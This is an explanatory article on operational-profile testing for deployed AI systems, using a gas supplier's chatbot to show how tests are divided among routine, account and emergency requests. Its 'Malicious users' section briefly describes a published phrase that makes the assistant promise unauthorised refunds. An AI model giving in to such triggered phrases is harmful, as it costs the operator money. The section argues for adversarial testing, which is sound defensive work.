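# Operational-profile testing for deployed AI systems: dividing tests among classes of input to minimise accident risk

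## Demands, failures and the problem of dividing a test budget

Operational-profile testing is a method from software reliability engineering, which measures how often programs fail in use. Testers divide the requests a program may receive into classes, estimate how often each class occurs, and use these estimates to help divide a limited number of tests among the classes. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), a manual for suppliers of the European Space Agency, describes experience with the method on telephone systems, space software and the protection system of a nuclear power station. Since 2025, researchers have also applied it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots.

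Suppose a gas supplier plans to put such a chatbot on its website. Most customers will ask routine questions about opening hours or tariffs. Some will ask about their own account, such as why a bill has doubled. A few will write that they smell gas. Someone has to write each test, run it and judge the answer, and the supplier has the resources for 1,000 tests before launch. It must decide how many to devote to each kind of request.

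### The terms

A *demand* is one complete use of the system that can succeed or fail. For the gas supplier it is a whole conversation, because a billing dispute may take six messages and only the end shows whether the assistant settled it. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) mentions other units, such as a single image for a classifier and a trip or driving scenario for a self-driving car. The unit must also suit the statistical method. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) takes a task of one or more prompts as the unit and assumes that each task starts in a fresh chat session. If the assistant remembers earlier conversations, one outcome can affect the next, and the arithmetic of independent trials no longer applies.

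A *failure* is a demand on which the system does not deliver the service its users require. Language models, unlike conventional software, have no specification to judge this by, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out, so people informally count factual errors or departures from an expert's answer. The supplier therefore has to write its own definition, and some of the choices are debatable. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count it as a success when a system recognises that it lacks support for an answer and passes the case to a human. That seems right for a disputed bill, but it is wrong for a gas leak if the human won't see the case until Monday.

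The *oracle* is whatever decides whether an output counts as a failure. It may be a reviewer with a checklist, a program, or another language model. Oracles sometimes pass bad answers and fail good ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. When Rabanser's group dropped those tasks, measured accuracy rose significantly for the models they tested.

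The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of demands in actual use. John Musa of Bell Labs worked out the best-known procedure for building one. Testers divide the demands into non-overlapping groups called *classes*, which here are routine, account and emergency. The *class failure rate* is the probability that a demand from one class, drawn as it occurs in use, ends in failure. *Severity* is the size of the harm a failure causes, on a stated scale.

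### Two sums

Write pᵢ for the share of demands that fall in class i, and θᵢ for the failure rate of that class. The law of total probability then gives the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that the next demand fails:

probability of failure on demand = p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂ + … + pₙθₙ = Σ pᵢθᵢ

Let sᵢ be the average severity of a failure in class i. The expected harm from the next demand is

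risk per demand = Σ pᵢθᵢsᵢ

With invented but plausible figures for the gas supplier, the two sums come out as follows.

| Class | Share pᵢ | Failure rate θᵢ | Severity sᵢ | Failures per 1,000 demands | Harm per 1,000 demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.90 | 0.02 | 1 | 18 | 18 |
| Account | 0.09 | 0.05 | 10 | 4.5 | 45 |
| Emergency | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| All | 1.00 | | | 23.5 | 1,063 |

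The probability of failure on demand is 0.0235 and the risk per demand is 1.063. Emergencies produce about 4% of the failures but 94% of the harm.

If the supplier divides its 1,000 tests in proportion to the profile, the emergency class receives ten. An assistant that mishandles one emergency in ten has a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of passing all ten. Moving tests into the emergency class makes that less likely, but gives a rougher estimate for the requests that make up nearly all the traffic. An *allocation rule* is a formula for dividing the tests among the classes. Any such rule faces a circularity, because the best division depends on the class failure rates, which the tests are supposed to measure.

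Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, applied the first sum to language models that read the official hazard statements for a chemical off a web page. They declared a profile in which 20% of substances carry one statement and 80% carry several. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, failed none of its 20 runs on substances with one statement and 30 of its 70 runs on those with several, which gives a probability of failure of about 0.34. If the two shares were reversed, the same results would give 0.09.

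The sum is exact for any division into classes, even if the members of a class behave differently. Testers hope they behave alike, because a few tests then reveal a lot about the class. However, θᵢ must refer to demands as they arise in use. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, note that testers of self-driving cars normally generate the scenarios within a class from a different distribution than the one found in use, for example with an algorithm that searches for trouble. The failure rate among those scenarios is not θᵢ, so using it uncorrected in the sum gives a wrong total.

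### Why a fixed program has a failure probability

Software does not wear out, and a conventional program that starts from the same state and receives the same input gives the same output every time. Strigini and Littlewood argue that it still has a failure probability, because nobody knows which inputs will come next or which possible inputs will make it fail.

Even if the supplier had a complete list of the demands its assistant gets wrong, it could not tell whether the next customer would bring one of them. But it could calculate the exact probability of failure on demand by adding up the probabilities that the operational profile assigns to the demands on the list. This sum is Σ P(x)F(x), where P(x) is the probability of demand x and F(x) is 1 if x fails and 0 if it succeeds. Without the list, the sum still has a definite value, but the supplier does not know it, and tests provide evidence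 about its size. The failing demands usually fall into *failure regions*, sets of inputs that fail for the same reason and that one repair would fix. Such a repair lowers the failure probability by the total probability of the inputs in the region.

Language models add randomness of their own because they normally sample each successive piece of text from a distribution they compute. The same request can therefore get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. F(x) then takes values between 0 and 1, and the sum keeps its form. Operators cannot reliably remove this randomness. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, the parameter that governs the sampling, to zero wherever the provider allowed it and ran every task five times, but outcomes still differed from run to run. They attribute the variation that remains at zero temperature to causes such as rounding in parallel arithmetic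 and the load that other users place on the server.

This means that one pass no longer shows that the system will handle a demand correctly every time. Testers may also be tempted to count repeats as new demands. Tunctürk and colleagues submitted nine substances ten times each to three models, 270 calls in all, of which 267 were usable. All seven failures of one model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, came from a single substance. The researchers put their effective sample size somewhere between 9 and 267, so it is unclear how much information the repeats added.

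The value of repeating a test question depends on how much results vary between runs of the same question and how much they vary between questions. *New Report*, a 2026 announcement by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares two sets of test questions on which a group of models scored about 83% on average. On word problems about small tables, the models tended to get a given question consistently right or consistently wrong, and results differed a good deal between questions. On judging whether arguments are logically valid, results varied more between runs of the same question and less between questions. If a new question costs the same as a repeat, it always provides at least as much information, but choosing the repeat loses much more information on the table problems.

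### Debug testing and acceptance testing

*Debug testing* is meant to provoke failures so that developers can fix them. *Acceptance testing* provides evidence for a claim about how often the system will fail in use. Zhao compares them to driving lessons and the driving examination. The instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvre the pupil does badly, while the examiner follows a set protocol meant to resemble ordinary driving.

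At the gas supplier, a debug tester might write messages full of misspellings, or mention a smell of gas only in the fourth paragraph of a complaint about a bill. If 40 of 200 such messages fail, the developers have 40 useful cases to study. But the 20% failure rate doesn't estimate how often the system would fail for customers, because the tester chose the messages for their difficulty. An acceptance tester who drew 200 conversations according to the operational profile would expect four or five failures. These would offer little guidance on what to repair, but the tester could use the results to estimate the failure rate for customers.

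The purposes can overlap. Zhao and colleagues observe that sampling from the profile sometimes improves a system more than deliberately looking for faults, because some faults very rarely cause failures and sampling tends to expose those that cause them most often. Tests aimed at finding faults can also be used for estimation through *importance sampling*, which means testing some demands more often than they occur and then reweighting the results. The reweighting works only if the tester knows the selection probabilities and has included every part of actual use.

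### Reliability, safety and security

Reliability concerns how often a system fails, and safety concerns whether its failures do unacceptable harm. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that a system is safe but unreliable if its failures are frequent and always harmless, and that it can be reliable but unsafe if they are rare and catastrophic.

Suppose a competitor offers the gas supplier a second assistant with the failure rates reversed, so that it fails on 10% of routine requests, 5% of account requests and 2% of emergencies. Its probability of failure on demand is 0.0947, four times that of the first assistant, but its risk per demand is 0.335, less than a third of the first assistant's. A buyer would therefore choose the first assistant for reliability but the second to reduce risk.

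That verdict depends on the severity scale. If a botched emergency counted as less than 90 botched routine answers, rather than 1,000, the first assistant would have the lower risk as well. Rabanser and colleagues also multiply the probability of a violation by its expected severity, but they score severity as 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, so four low-severity violations count as much as one high-severity violation. They exclude the result from their overall reliability score because an average can hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

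Strigini and Littlewood also allow for setting a separate target for each kind of failure instead of using a single sum. In their example, the operator of a telephone switch can tolerate losing an occasional call but needs high reliability against losing the whole switch, which would cut off emergency calls. They add that some assessors will refuse to convert deaths and money into a common unit. The single sum is more convenient for dividing a test budget, provided whoever uses it states the scale and checks whether a different scale would change the answer.

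The operational profile covers customers who want help with their gas supply, but not attackers. An attacker picks whichever demand will break the system and, as Zhao notes, adapts to the defences, so the frequencies of demands in ordinary use cannot bound the security risk.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

Developers usually report a language model's performance as its average accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. These scores are useful for comparing models but should not be read as failure rates, as the two assistants show. On a benchmark with equal numbers of routine, account and emergency questions, both would be expected to score 94.3%. Yet one fails customers four times as often as the other, and the one that fails less often carries three times the risk. An average that weights the classes equally leaves out how often each class occurs, which is needed to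 calculate the failure rate, and how severe its failures are, which is also needed to calculate the risk.

The frequencies alone can greatly change the overall success rate. In an evaluation by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that Zhao cites, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions resemble the easier test and the rest resemble the harder one, the user should expect about 87% correct answers. Reversing the proportions lowers this to about 59%.

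NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The distinction helps evaluators report honest error bars, but generalized accuracy still does not show how accurate the system will be in operation, because the wider population consists of questions like those the benchmark's designers chose, in the proportions they chose.

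*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, a 2026 study, tested OpenAI's consumer health assistant on 60 case descriptions written by clinicians, each under 16 test conditions, for 960 responses. The assistant recognised classic emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reaction, but it rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. It advised patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. This result is a serious warning, but it is an incomplete estimate of the class failure rate, because the rate in use depends on how often people with each medical condition consult the assistant. Performance also varied widely within the emergency class, so a tester who had sampled only strokes would have wrongly concluded that the assistant handles emergencies well.

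An operational claim has to state what a score leaves implicit. Zhao gives a hypothetical claim for a billing assistant that, for a stated population of customers and a stated version of the service, the probability that a conversation ends in a serious failure is below 2.5%, with 95% confidence. If tests gave an estimate of 1.8% with an upper confidence bound of 2.9%, the supplier could not make the claim, even though the estimate is below the limit.

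### Learned systems

Everything so far applies to any software whose demands testers can count and judge. Systems that learn from data, such as language models, image classifiers and self-driving vehicles, are harder to test this way for two reasons. Testers know little about these systems' failure regions, so they have little basis for grouping demands into classes whose members will succeed or fail together. Updates such as a new model, a reworded instruction or a changed document collection can also alter the class failure rates after the supplier has run its 1,000 tests.

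## How an operational profile is built, for a telephone service and for an AI system

The shares used so far for the gas supplier's requests (90% routine, 9% account and 1% emergency) are invented. A real supplier has to estimate them, usually starting with the method John Musa developed for telephone systems.

### Musa's method

Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, set out a method for finding the profile by working down through five levels. Testers first estimate how much use comes from each type of customer (the organisations or people who acquire the product) and then from each type of user within those customers. They divide each user type's activity among system modes, such as normal traffic and overload, and then among functions, which are tasks as the user sees them. Finally, they translate the functions into operations, which are tasks as the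 finished software carries them out.

Multiplying the shares at each level gives the share of total use. If business customers generate 40% of a telephone service's traffic, sales staff generate half of that, and faxes make up 30% of the sales staff's traffic, then faxes from sales staff make up 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 6% of all use. Adding the corresponding figures for every other group gives the overall share of faxes.

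Later versions of the method are shorter. Williams and Musa (2014), in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, describe five steps:

1. Identify everyone and everything that can start an operation. Musa's *How is an Operational Profile Developed?* (1999) lists users, external systems and the system itself. Testers can easily forget the last two, along with the administrators who maintain the product.
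2. List the operations each of them starts, using requirements, manuals and earlier releases. As a rough guide, each operation should differ from the others by more than 100 lines of code.
3. Have an expert on each type of user review the list. It typically contains between 20 and several hundred operations.
4. Find out how often each operation occurs, from system logs, business records or the marketing department, or by estimating if nothing else is available.
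5. Divide each rate by the total. If 17,000 of every 100,000 operations are fax calls, their probability is 0.17.

Musa's running example is Fone Follower, a call-forwarding service. Musa (1999), in *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model*, adapted it from a real AT&T project, changing the name and some details. Subscribers enter the numbers where they expect to be at different times, and the service forwards their voice and fax calls accordingly. Unanswered voice calls go to the subscriber's pager, if they have one, and then to voicemail. The figures differ a little between versions. Williams and Musa use the following profile to distribute 500 tests.

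| Operation | Probability | Tests in proportion | Tests after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice calls (five operations) | 0.73 | 365 | 365 |
| Fax call | 0.17 | 85 | 85 |
| Enter forwarding numbers | 0.09 | 45 | 45 |
| Audit part of the number database | 0.009 | 5 | 5 |
| Add subscriber | 0.0005 | 0 | 1 |
| Delete subscriber | 0.0005 | 0 | 1 |
| Recover from hardware failure | 0.000001 | 0 | 2 |

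The last column reflects two corrections. First, every operation gets at least one test, a minimum that applies to adding and deleting subscribers. Second, critical operations get extra tests. Williams and Musa call an operation *critical* if its failure would have a great impact on human life, cost or what the system can do, and recovery from hardware failure is critical. They multiply a critical operation's share by the ratio of the whole system's failure target to the operation's own target. The system as a whole may fail 100 times per million calls, but the target for recovery is 0.025 failures per million. The ratio is 4,000, so recovery receives 500 × 0.000001 × 4,000 = 2 tests.

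This rule avoids the usual circularity of allocation rules because it uses target failure rates instead of actual ones. If the gas supplier set a target for emergencies twenty times stricter than its overall target, the emergency class would get 200 of the 1,000 tests instead of ten. In Fone Follower, though, the correction achieves very little, because a recovery routine that failed half the time would still have a 25% chance of passing both tests.

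Williams and Musa use a small calculation to justify dividing testing time in proportion to use. Operation A accounts for 90% of use and operation B for 10%. Each contains ten faults, and the team has ten hours, enough to find and fix ten faults. If the team spends five hours on each operation, five faults remain in each, and the total weighted by use is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5. If it spends nine hours on A and one on B, the weighted total is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. Spending all ten hours on A would reduce it further, to 1.0. The example therefore shows that proportional testing is better than equal testing, but not that it is the best division.

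The way tests are chosen within each operation can also distort the estimated failure rate. According to Musa's StickyMinds article *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, testers choose with equal probability among the sets of input values that cause different processing, such as fax calls forwarded within the local area. Suppose there are three such sets (local, national and international), and only international faxes fail, 6% of the time. If they make up 2% of faxes, the operation's failure rate is 0.12%. Testing the three sets equally would give an expected failure rate of 2%, nearly seventeen times too high.

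Building the profile is the most laborious part of the method. Strigini and Littlewood cite Musa's estimate that it takes between one person-week and one person-year, and about two person-months for a typical project with ten developers. The profile shows testers where use is concentrated. In AT&T's Definity telephone exchange, 20% of the operations accounted for 90% of use. Customers reported a tenth as many problems as with the previous major release, but the developers had introduced other quality techniques at the same time, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the profile alone.

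### How much errors in the profile matter

In the StickyMinds article, Musa argues that practitioners can usually find or estimate the occurrence rates, and that the advantage of having a profile, even one with errors, "far outweighs not having one at all".

This is plausible as advice on finding faults, since a team that thinks faxes make up 15% of use when they make up 17% will still test roughly the right things. Estimating reliability requires a more accurate profile. Strigini and Littlewood warn that profile errors can in theory make an estimate radically wrong, anywhere between 0 and 1. For example, if a program always fails on one class of input and never on the others, testers who leave that class out will see no failures, even if it makes up nearly all of actual use.

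If testers assign a share δ of demands to class i when it belongs to class j, their estimate of the probability of failure on demand is wrong by δ(θⱼ − θᵢ), which is small if the two classes have similar failure rates. Their estimate of risk per demand is wrong by δ(θⱼsⱼ − θᵢsᵢ), which can be very large if one class is much more dangerous than the other.

Suppose the gas supplier's true shares are 80% routine, 17% account and 3% emergency, instead of 90%, 9% and 1%. With the same class failure rates, the probability of failure on demand rises from 0.0235 to 0.0275, an error many suppliers could tolerate. The risk per demand rises from 1.06 to 3.10, almost entirely because of the two extra emergencies in every hundred conversations. Musa's claim therefore holds reasonably well for this supplier's reliability but fails for its risk.

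Experiments on conventional software give mixed results. Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996), in *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs. testing accuracy*, studied models that predict how reliability improves as developers remove faults. They used a system with known faults so that they could compare predicted reliability with achieved reliability under various profiles. Profile errors did not greatly affect the accuracy of the predictions, though the effect depended on how accurately the system had been tested. Chen, Mathur and Rego, in *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates*, simulated programs as random flow graphs and found that the error in four such models grew nonlinearly with the error in the profile. A small effect from small profile errors therefore doesn't imply a proportionally small effect from larger ones.

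A profile must also be more accurate when the required reliability is higher. Strigini and Littlewood point out that an inaccuracy too small to affect a claim of one failure in a thousand demands could invalidate a claim of one in a million.

### What counts as one demand to a language model

For a telephone service, a demand has an obvious beginning and end. The gas supplier uses the whole conversation as its unit, but it still needs rules for where a conversation starts and stops. In an example from Zhao, a billing dispute starts with a new request and ends when the customer gets an adequate answer, is transferred to a human or abandons the conversation, or when it reaches a preset length. The supplier must decide how to score each ending. Abandonment is especially hard to score, because a customer who stops typing may have got what they wanted or may have given up.

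Some conversations also change subject. If a customer asks about opening hours and then mentions a smell of gas, the supplier could count the conversation as one demand in the emergency class, or as two separate demands. If it counts two, the emergency demand begins with the exchange about opening hours already in the model's context, which a test in a fresh chat would not reproduce.

Counting individual messages would avoid these decisions, but the outcomes would not be independent, because an assistant that misreads a bill in its first reply will probably repeat the mistake in the next five. Strigini and Littlewood discuss the same problem for spacecraft software and recommend treating a whole mission, or a phase of one, as a single test if its successive operations are strongly correlated.

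The profile also depends on whether the supplier counts conversations or messages. Suppose a routine request takes one message from the customer, an account request six and an emergency two. Account requests, which make up 9% of conversations, would then make up 37% of messages. A supplier that combined shares of messages with failure rates for whole conversations would get the wrong total.

AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, need a larger unit. Zhao suggests using a complete mission as the unit, including the intermediate actions, because an agent can reach the right result and still do damage on the way. The profile would then have to cover the tools available, the agent's permissions and the state of the systems it works on.

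### Choosing the classes

A language model runs essentially the same code for every request, so its classes of input have to come from features of the demands rather than from Musa's rule of thumb about 100 lines of code. For a billing assistant, Zhao suggests using the customer's intent, language and circumstances, and the conditions under which the system retrieves documents.

Tunctürk and colleagues recommend features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task and the availability of evidence. Their experiment separated two classes of chemical by the number of hazard statements, which is part of the answer the model has to extract. This worked for tests with known answers, but an operator could not sort incoming requests this way. The researchers therefore note that a usage log would need a substitute visible in the input, such as the size of the molecule.

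Features also interact. Strigini and Littlewood give the example of a hospital program whose patients are 45% male and 10% pregnant. A test generator that treated the two features as independent would make 4.5% of its patients pregnant men. The gas supplier could make a less obvious mistake of the same kind if 10% of its conversations are in Polish, 1% are emergencies, and it assumes that 0.1% are emergencies in Polish. The real share could be higher, because frightened people may be more likely to write in their first language.

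Recording every combination quickly becomes impractical. Ten topics, five languages and four types of customer make 200 classes, so 1,000 tests would average only five per class. Merging classes gives each one more tests but hides differences within it. Customers can word even a narrow demand, such as a question about one tariff, in many ways, and the tests should reflect how often they use each wording.

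### What usage studies supply

Developers of general chatbots have published usage figures that resemble a ready-made operational profile. Anthropic's Clio, described in 2024, uses a language model to summarise conversations and group the summaries, so analysts can see how common each kind of use is without reading private chats. How People Use ChatGPT, a 2025 paper by OpenAI staff and academic economists, found that nearly 80% of conversations were about practical guidance, seeking information or writing.

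A developer could use such shares as weights for broad classes to estimate how reliable a general chatbot is for its users as a whole. They are much less useful for estimating risk, because the categories describe topics, and a topic such as practical guidance can include both harmless and dangerous requests. Clio also drops groups that are too small, to protect privacy, and these may include the rare uses that matter most when severity is high.

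The bigger problem for the gas supplier is that these are other companies' users. Zhao regards any public dataset as only a proxy until someone establishes how it relates to the intended use. The supplier's own records would be more relevant, but important groups may appear in them only a few times, privacy rules may restrict what the supplier can keep, and customers who leave feedback may not be typical.

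### Conditions without frequencies

Developers of self-driving vehicles define an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the vehicle is meant to operate. It might cover certain roads in daylight, at up to 50 km/h, in dry weather or light rain. The domain sets the limits of use but does not specify how often each condition occurs. Zhao therefore calls for assigning probabilities to the scenarios, routes, weather, traffic and driver behaviour within it.

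Two cities could use the same vehicle within the same domain and still have different failure rates. If the vehicle fails on one dry trip in 10,000 and four rainy trips in 10,000, a city where it rains on 5% of trips has 1.15 failures per 10,000 trips, and a city where it rains on 40% has 2.2. The second rate is nearly twice the first, but the domain doesn't specify how often it rains. A list of the subjects that a chatbot supports has the same limitation, because it doesn't show how often users ask about each one.

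### Estimating a share from a log

Once the gas supplier has logged some conversations, it can estimate the profile by counting. If 10 of 1,000 conversations are emergencies, the obvious estimate is 1%. But if none are, an estimate of zero would remove emergencies from the risk calculation.

Tunctürk and colleagues propose an interval from a statistical method called the imprecise Dirichlet model. Ordinary Bayesian estimation starts with a prior belief about the profile, which acts like a number of imaginary demands added to the log. The imprecise version fixes only their total number, s, and allows any division of them among the classes. For a class seen m times in M logged demands, the lowest expected share results if none of the imaginary demands belongs to that class, and the highest if all of them do:

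m/(s + M) ≤ expected share ≤ (m + s)/(s + M)

With M = 1,000 and s = 2, the interval for the share of a class that never appeared runs from 0 to 2/1,002, or 0.2%. If that class is gas emergencies, with a failure rate of 0.10 and a severity of 1,000, a share at the top of that interval would contribute 0.2 to the risk per demand. This is about three times the 0.063 that the classes in the log, routine and account requests, contribute together under the original profile.

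The interval covers only the choice of prior and leaves out sampling error, so it is narrower than a confidence interval. For a class seen 10 times in 1,000 demands, it runs from 1.0% to 1.2%, while a conventional 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. For a class never seen in those 1,000 demands, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit is about 0.3%. A cautious supplier would use the wider confidence limits for a dangerous class. Neither calculation helps if the log covers a period or a group of customers unrepresentative of the system's future use.

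### New products and different users

A new product has no usage log, but Musa argues that companies rarely approve a product without a business case, which has to estimate how much people will use each function. Strigini and Littlewood are less optimistic about such estimates. They say engineers who know an industrial plant may be able to judge how often its control software will perform each task, but forecasts for systems that people use directly often prove wrong because users find unforeseen uses for them. New features can also change how often people use the old ones.

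The gas supplier could start with records from its call centre, but these would overstate the share of emergencies if most people who smell gas keep phoning instead of using the chat. A limited launch would provide better figures, and comparing later use with the test profile would at least reveal large errors. Strigini and Littlewood also advise including the profile in the project documents that the client approves, to avoid a dispute if the software proves unreliable only because the client used it differently.

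Operational profiles also differ between users. Suppose landlords account for a tenth of the gas supplier's conversations, and their requests are 60% routine, 35% account and 5% emergency. With the same failure rate in each class, the probability of failure on demand is 0.0345 for landlords, compared with 0.0235 for all customers. Landlords' risk per demand is 5.19, about five times the average. An average profile is adequate for predicting the supplier's total losses, but it would mislead a landlord deciding whether to rely on the assistant.

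The supplier can calculate a separate figure for each group by applying different weights to the same test results. This requires no extra tests, but it works only if each class's failure rate is the same for every group. A language model's failure rates may differ between groups because landlords and tenants can describe the same problem in different words. Testing each group separately avoids the assumption but requires many more tests. For small groups, Zhao suggests partial pooling, which draws each group's estimate towards the overall pattern when the group has little data.

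### Planning for a range of profiles

If the supplier can't justify a single profile, it can calculate results for a set of plausible ones. Suppose it believes that between 5% and 17% of requests concern accounts, between 0.5% and 3% are emergencies, and the rest are routine. The probability of failure on demand is then between 0.0219 and 0.0275, and the risk per demand is between 0.54 and 3.10. The worst case is easy to find because both figures are linear in the shares. The supplier gives the worst class the largest share the limits allow, then does the same for the next worst, and so on.

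When Tunctürk and colleagues let the share of single-statement chemicals vary from 5% to 35% instead of fixing it at 20%, the range of failure probabilities for their three-model system widened from 0.0264 to 0.0382. More than two-thirds of the wider range still came from uncertainty about the models, so in this case more testing would have narrowed the range more than a better profile would.

A worst-case profile can also guide the choice of tests. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing Process* (Cao, Dong and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which users divide their time equally between two modules, but the tester knows only that the first module's share is between 48% and 62%. A tester who assumes 62% delivers software with an expected reliability 3.4% below the best achievable. Planning for the worst case reduces that shortfall to 0.8%. A tester who guesses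 56% does slightly better, with a shortfall of about 0.7%, so the worst-case plan mainly protects against a bad guess. The calculation assumes that the tester knows how many defects each module contains, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic.

### Malicious users

Attackers are a harder problem because they can make a rare failure common. Suppose a phrase makes the gas supplier's assistant promise a £500 refund. Customers type it by chance once in a million conversations, so the supplier, which handles 100,000 conversations a month, would expect one failure every ten months. Then someone posts the phrase on a forum, and it turns up in one conversation in a thousand. The assistant has not changed, but it now fails 100 times a month.

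If the supplier allows every possible profile in order to cover this case, the worst profile consists entirely of the demand most likely to fail. If even one demand always fails, the worst-case probability of failure is 1, so the calculation can't distinguish a good assistant from a bad one. For conventional programs, Bishop (2002) rescaled a reliability bound according to how often each segment of code runs, which in some cases gave a maximum failure rate that holds for any change of profile. This method seems hard to apply to a language model, because ordinary requests and attacks run through the same code.

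A more practical approach is to put known kinds of abuse in a separate class, with a wide range for its share of inputs, and to test that class by trying to break the system. To support a separate claim about security, Zhao recommends adversarial testing together with worst-case reasoning or game-theoretic reasoning, which accounts for the attacker's likely responses. The possibility of abuse also affects which faults to repair first. In the refund example, the fault triggered by the phrase would rank near the bottom by frequency in ordinary use, but repairing it before anyone publishes the phrase would prevent 100 failures a month.

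## What dividing inputs into classes gains over random testing

Dividing demands into classes takes work. The gas supplier could avoid it by using *random testing*, drawing 1,000 conversations at random from the whole operational profile and ignoring the classes. *Partition testing* fixes in advance how many tests each class receives, then draws at random within each class.

Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, trace the debate over random and partition testing to two textbooks from the late 1970s. Myers called random testing "probably the poorest" way to design tests, while Thayer, Lipow and Nelson recommended it for a program's final tests. Most later comparisons use the *detection probability*, the chance that a set of tests produces at least one failure. For n random tests it is 1 − (1 − θ)^n, where θ is the probability of failure on demand. For partition testing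 it is 1 minus the product of (1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ over all the classes, where nᵢ is the number of tests in class i and θᵢ is the probability of failure for inputs in that class.

### Homogeneous classes

A class is *homogeneous* if the system either succeeds on every input in it or fails on every input in it. One test is then enough for each class, because its result holds for all the other inputs. If the gas supplier's three classes were homogeneous, the supplier would need three tests instead of 1,000.

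Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, explain why testers cannot count on this. In one of their examples, a program reads the lengths of a triangle's sides and reports whether the triangle is equilateral, isosceles or scalene. Suppose a tester groups the inputs by both the correct answer and the program's answer. One group contains the equilateral triangles that the program calls equilateral, another the isosceles triangles that it calls equilateral, and so on. Every group is homogeneous, since the program is either right about all its members or wrong about all of them. One test from each non-empty group would therefore reveal a failure or prove the program correct.

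Those tests are hard to choose. A tester can easily write down an isosceles triangle, but can't deliberately pick one that the program classifies as equilateral without knowing whether such a triangle exists. Trying many isosceles triangles without finding one doesn't prove that none exists. The tester would have to show that all the mismatched groups are empty, which amounts to proving the program correct without testing it. Hamlet and Taylor conclude that perfect classes generally can't be obtained. After a failure, a tester can always define a class that would have exposed it, but Hamlet and Taylor compare this to shooting an arrow and then painting the target around it.

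Imperfect classes can still be useful. If a programmer worries about one awkward condition and groups the inputs that trigger it, the program may fail on nearly all of them. In that case, a test from the group will probably expose the fault and show where to look for it.

Even with perfect classes, testing by class can be slower than random testing if the analysis takes too long. *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2015) compares random testing with an ideal method that tests each homogeneous class exactly once but spends extra time on analysis. It measures progress by the share of all inputs that belong to classes already tested. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, the ideal method reaches 90% sooner only if it takes less than 41 milliseconds per test. For 99%, the paper's formula gives a limit of about 370 milliseconds. This matters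 little for the gas supplier, because sorting a conversation into one of three classes takes far less effort than judging the assistant's answers.

### The simulations

In 1984, Duran and Ntafos used simulations to see how much imperfect classes help. According to Hamlet and Taylor, they ran one test in each of 25 or 50 classes and compared this with the same total number of random tests. Each class received a random share of use. It had a 2% chance of a failure rate above 98%, meaning nearly all its inputs failed, and otherwise had a failure rate below 4.9%.

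Partition testing did only slightly better than random testing. On average, 32 random tests were as effective as 25 tests spread over 25 classes. Under these assumptions, partition testing is not worthwhile if it raises the cost of each test by more than 28%.

Hamlet and Taylor found this so counterintuitive that they repeated the simulations, varying the number of classes, the number of tests per class and the distribution of failure rates. Random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. They then changed the model so that classes with high failure rates tended to be rare in use. The table gives some of their results for 25 classes.

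| What they changed | Range of settings | Effectiveness of random testing relative to partition testing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a class has a high failure rate | 1% to 30% | 91% to 100% |
| Limits on low and high failure rates | Below 20% or above 80%, to below 1% or above 99% | 99%, falling to 85% |
| Tendency of failure-prone classes to be rare in use | None to strong | 90%, falling to 77% |

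The second row shows that making the classes much more homogeneous helped partition testing only moderately. The gap widened when failure-prone classes were rare, because random tests seldom reach a rare class, while partition testing always tries it once. But at the most extreme setting, the figure for random testing recovered to 83%.

Hamlet and Taylor objected that programs in the original model failed on about 4% of inputs, an unrealistically high rate for released software. That objection is weaker for language models. GPT-4o, for example, incorrectly answered about 9% of the questions on the easier of the two reading tests that Zhao cites.

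Zualkernan and Lin, in *An Analysis of Output-Based Partition Testing for Heuristic Classification Expert Systems*, made a similar comparison for an earlier kind of AI, programs that applied experts' rules of thumb. They divided cases by the program's possible conclusions and simulated nine combinations of class sizes and failure rates. Taking the same number of tests from each class improved the chance of finding a failure over random testing, but the largest improvement in each combination was only 4% to 7.4%, and it disappeared as the number of classes or tests grew. They applied their results to MYCIN, a medical program whose evaluators had chosen at least one case from each of four types of meningitis. With only four cases, choosing them this way would have improved the chance of finding a failure by 2% to 7%.

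### Where the gain comes from

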